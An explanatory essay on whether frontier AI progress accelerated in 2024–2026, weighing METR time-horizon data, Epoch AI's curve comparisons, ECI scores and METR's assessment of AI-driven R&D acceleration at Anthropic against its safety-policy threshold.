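*I underestimated AI capabilities again* shows how quickly progress outpaced the old trend. When its author, a METR employee, made forecasts in early 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The 2019 to 2025 trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after the forecasts, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already almost halfway from five hours to that figure, and the author's forecasts for software engineering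 seemed much too conservative.

If the 3.5-month and 3.6-month estimates cover similar periods, they suggest that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has kept a steady exponential pace since, including in 2026. METR's suite is poorly suited to checking this, though, because it became unreliable above 16 hours just when a second speed-up would have appeared.

The data also don't date the first break very precisely. A comment in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong discussion, suggests it could be as late as mid-2024. The commenter prefers that date because it would fit the spread of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method published in 2024, but also wonders about cleaner training data. Because the date is uncertain by several months, a chart can't show which of these was responsible.

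### Different curves through the same points

Progress can speed up suddenly, which puts a bend in the trend line, or gradually, with the pace increasing a little every month. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months of releases, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the period, would change which curve predicted best. Analysts often chart only models that set a record, which can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including daily values interpolated between records, and reached the same general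 conclusions with all four.

On the first three measures, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave much better predictions than a single straight line from 2023 on. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label here, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same few months.

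Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. An invented example shows how much the choice of curve matters. All four curves below pass through the same three scores, which rise by 8 points in the first year and 16 in the second.

| Shape of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 0 | 8 | 24 | 40 | 56 |
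| Quadratic | 0 | 8 | 24 | 48 | 80 |
| Exponential | 0 | 8 | 24 | 56 | 120 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 24 | 72 | Infinite |

If progress follows two straight lines, the speed-up happened once and is over. The hyperbolic curve, −24 + 96/(4 − *t*), rises without limit as year 4 approaches. Real scores have errors of several points, so the curves are even harder to tell apart than in the table. Anyone who uses one curve to forecast the next two years is relying mainly on a view about what drives progress.

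The fourth measure, the WeirdML V2 index, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at each task and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change.

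### The ECI frontier in November 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of time horizons, they would double about every 4.3 months at that rate, roughly in line with METR's measurements.

A line rising at that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 reaches 167.5 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five to six months ahead of the line. Scores showed little sign of faster progress until the summer. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, a rise of about 15 points a year from GPT-5's score. The record then rose by more than 11 points in five months, to 169 with GPT-6 Astra and then to 174 with Fable 5.2.

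Epoch AI said the new record was ahead of the earlier trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. Because two developers reached the same level, the record is less likely to be a lucky score for one model. But the two scores aren't independent, because an error in the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks would raise both. Epoch AI had also changed its fitting method since the September figures. The November releases are good evidence of a few unusually fast months, but much weaker evidence of a new long-term rate.

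### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic's internal information. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code volumes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

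METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its broader judgment was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The second range is wider because it allows for doubts about the measure as well as chance error in the slopes. The baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the speed-up that came with reasoning models.

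METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7 reported in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR could include newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. These points sit at the end of the chart, where each one strongly affects the slope. If an analyst dated public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, the last points would move earlier and the line would look steeper.

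METR's best guess was that the use of AI in research and development accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It considered that share very uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still account for much of Anthropic's progress, but it was growing no faster than before.

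There is little public evidence for the 80%. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents put little effort into them, and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Kwa (2026) tried to work from code instead, using the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the newer code is as good as the old and no wordier, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. Doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double progress, because experiments also take time and computing power.

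METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Outsiders can't recalculate the 1.9 figure because it depends on private benchmarks and models. The closest outside check is the public ECI, which also rose unusually fast that autumn.

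### Why a factor of two matters at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy ties certain safeguards to this slope. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a stronger one.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

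In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR reviewed Anthropic's report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the twofold threshold, based on her colleagues' findings and her own reading of the company's policy.

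The measurement can't settle whether the pace has doubled, because 2 lies well inside both of METR's ranges. The answer also depends on whether the policy's threshold applies to total progress or only to AI's contribution. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Total progress would then meet the threshold, but AI's contribution would not. A different baseline would also change the result, and METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

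### Catch-up by one developer

The frontier can speed up even if no developer does. Suppose developer A is at 150 and improves by 12 points a year, while B is at 140 and improves by 20. B overtakes A after 15 months, and from then on the frontier rises by 20 points a year instead of 12. That is 1.67 times as fast, although each developer's own rate has stayed the same.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this effect in revenue. Anthropic's sales were growing faster than OpenAI's, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once it had no more market share to gain.

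METR's estimate follows a single company, so this arithmetic can't have produced it. But a company that starts behind can progress faster by adopting methods that others have already proved, and it should slow down once it catches up. Separate trend lines for each developer would show whether that is happening. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to about 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so Anthropic wasn't the only company to progress quickly that autumn.

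### Faster growth in inputs

Progress could also speed up because developers are using more of some input, without AI contributing much to the research. METR's finding on training compute rules out one such explanation at Anthropic. Other inputs include staff, data, computing power for experiments and the computation a model uses for each answer. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration at Anthropic, but that METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted.

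The input explanation is stronger for the speed-up of 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points to reinforcement learning, which developers were scaling up from a small base. If it takes up 1% of a fixed computing budget, a developer can increase it fiftyfold before it takes up half the budget. After that, it can at most double again unless the whole budget grows. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It also considers the view that most of the gains came from longer reasoning, which would run into a similar limit on cost. Even so, two years of doublings every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old pace, and a later slowdown wouldn't undo that gain.

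Testing successive models with the same budget per task would show how much of the speed-up came from spending more on each answer. It matters more whether the pace holds after reinforcement learning stops taking a growing share of computing power. The pace should hold if research done by AI is now the main cause of the speed-up.

METR staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research usually gets harder as it advances and a company would have to increase its other inputs a lot to compensate. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

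### A step at one model

A single large improvement can look like a faster pace for months afterwards. Suppose a model jumps 6 points above a trend of 14 points a year, and later models improve at the old rate from there. Measured from just before the jump, progress over the first six months is 13 points instead of 7, or 1.86 times the trend. That ratio falls to 1.43 after a year and 1.21 after two years, whereas it would stay at 2 if the pace had really doubled.

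Claude Mythos Preview could have been such a step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier larger than Opus, in which case later models might return to the slower trend. According to the same analysis, Anthropic may also have tuned its models more for its private benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump on the AECI. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend line, compared with almost six for Mythos Preview.

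Thezvi considered this reading defensible on public models alone, but thought the unreleased models in METR's report ruled it out. Public results have since weakened it too. Fable 5 was already a Mythos-level model, and five months later Fable 5.2 scored about 11 points higher on the ECI, nearly twice the gain the old trend predicts. Another one-off jump could still explain this, so the next few releases will be more important evidence than the size of the latest gain.

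### Gains on tasks that are easy to score

All the measures that show a speed-up rely heavily on work that a program can check. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning. METR says the AECI may have overestimated the acceleration partly because it focuses on verifiable tasks. The ECI and time horizons would both rise if models had improved only at checkable tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it looks.

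Naam argues that this is largely what has happened, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate. The 50% horizon grew faster, but figures for only two dates can't show whether the pace changed. METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also mentions evidence in the other direction, that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

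A fixed set of realistic tasks could settle this, if the same kind of expert graded every major release against the same standard for a year or more. If progress has sped up generally, those grades should rise faster too. If progress has sped up only on checkable work, the gap between the ECI and those grades will widen.

The pace itself should become clearer sooner. From 174 in November 2026, the score would reach 181 by May 2027 and 188 by November 2027 at the old rate of 14 points a year. At twice that rate, it would reach 188 and 202 on the same dates. The two paths would be 7 points apart after six months, about the width of the interval around a leading model's score in September, and 14 points apart after a year.
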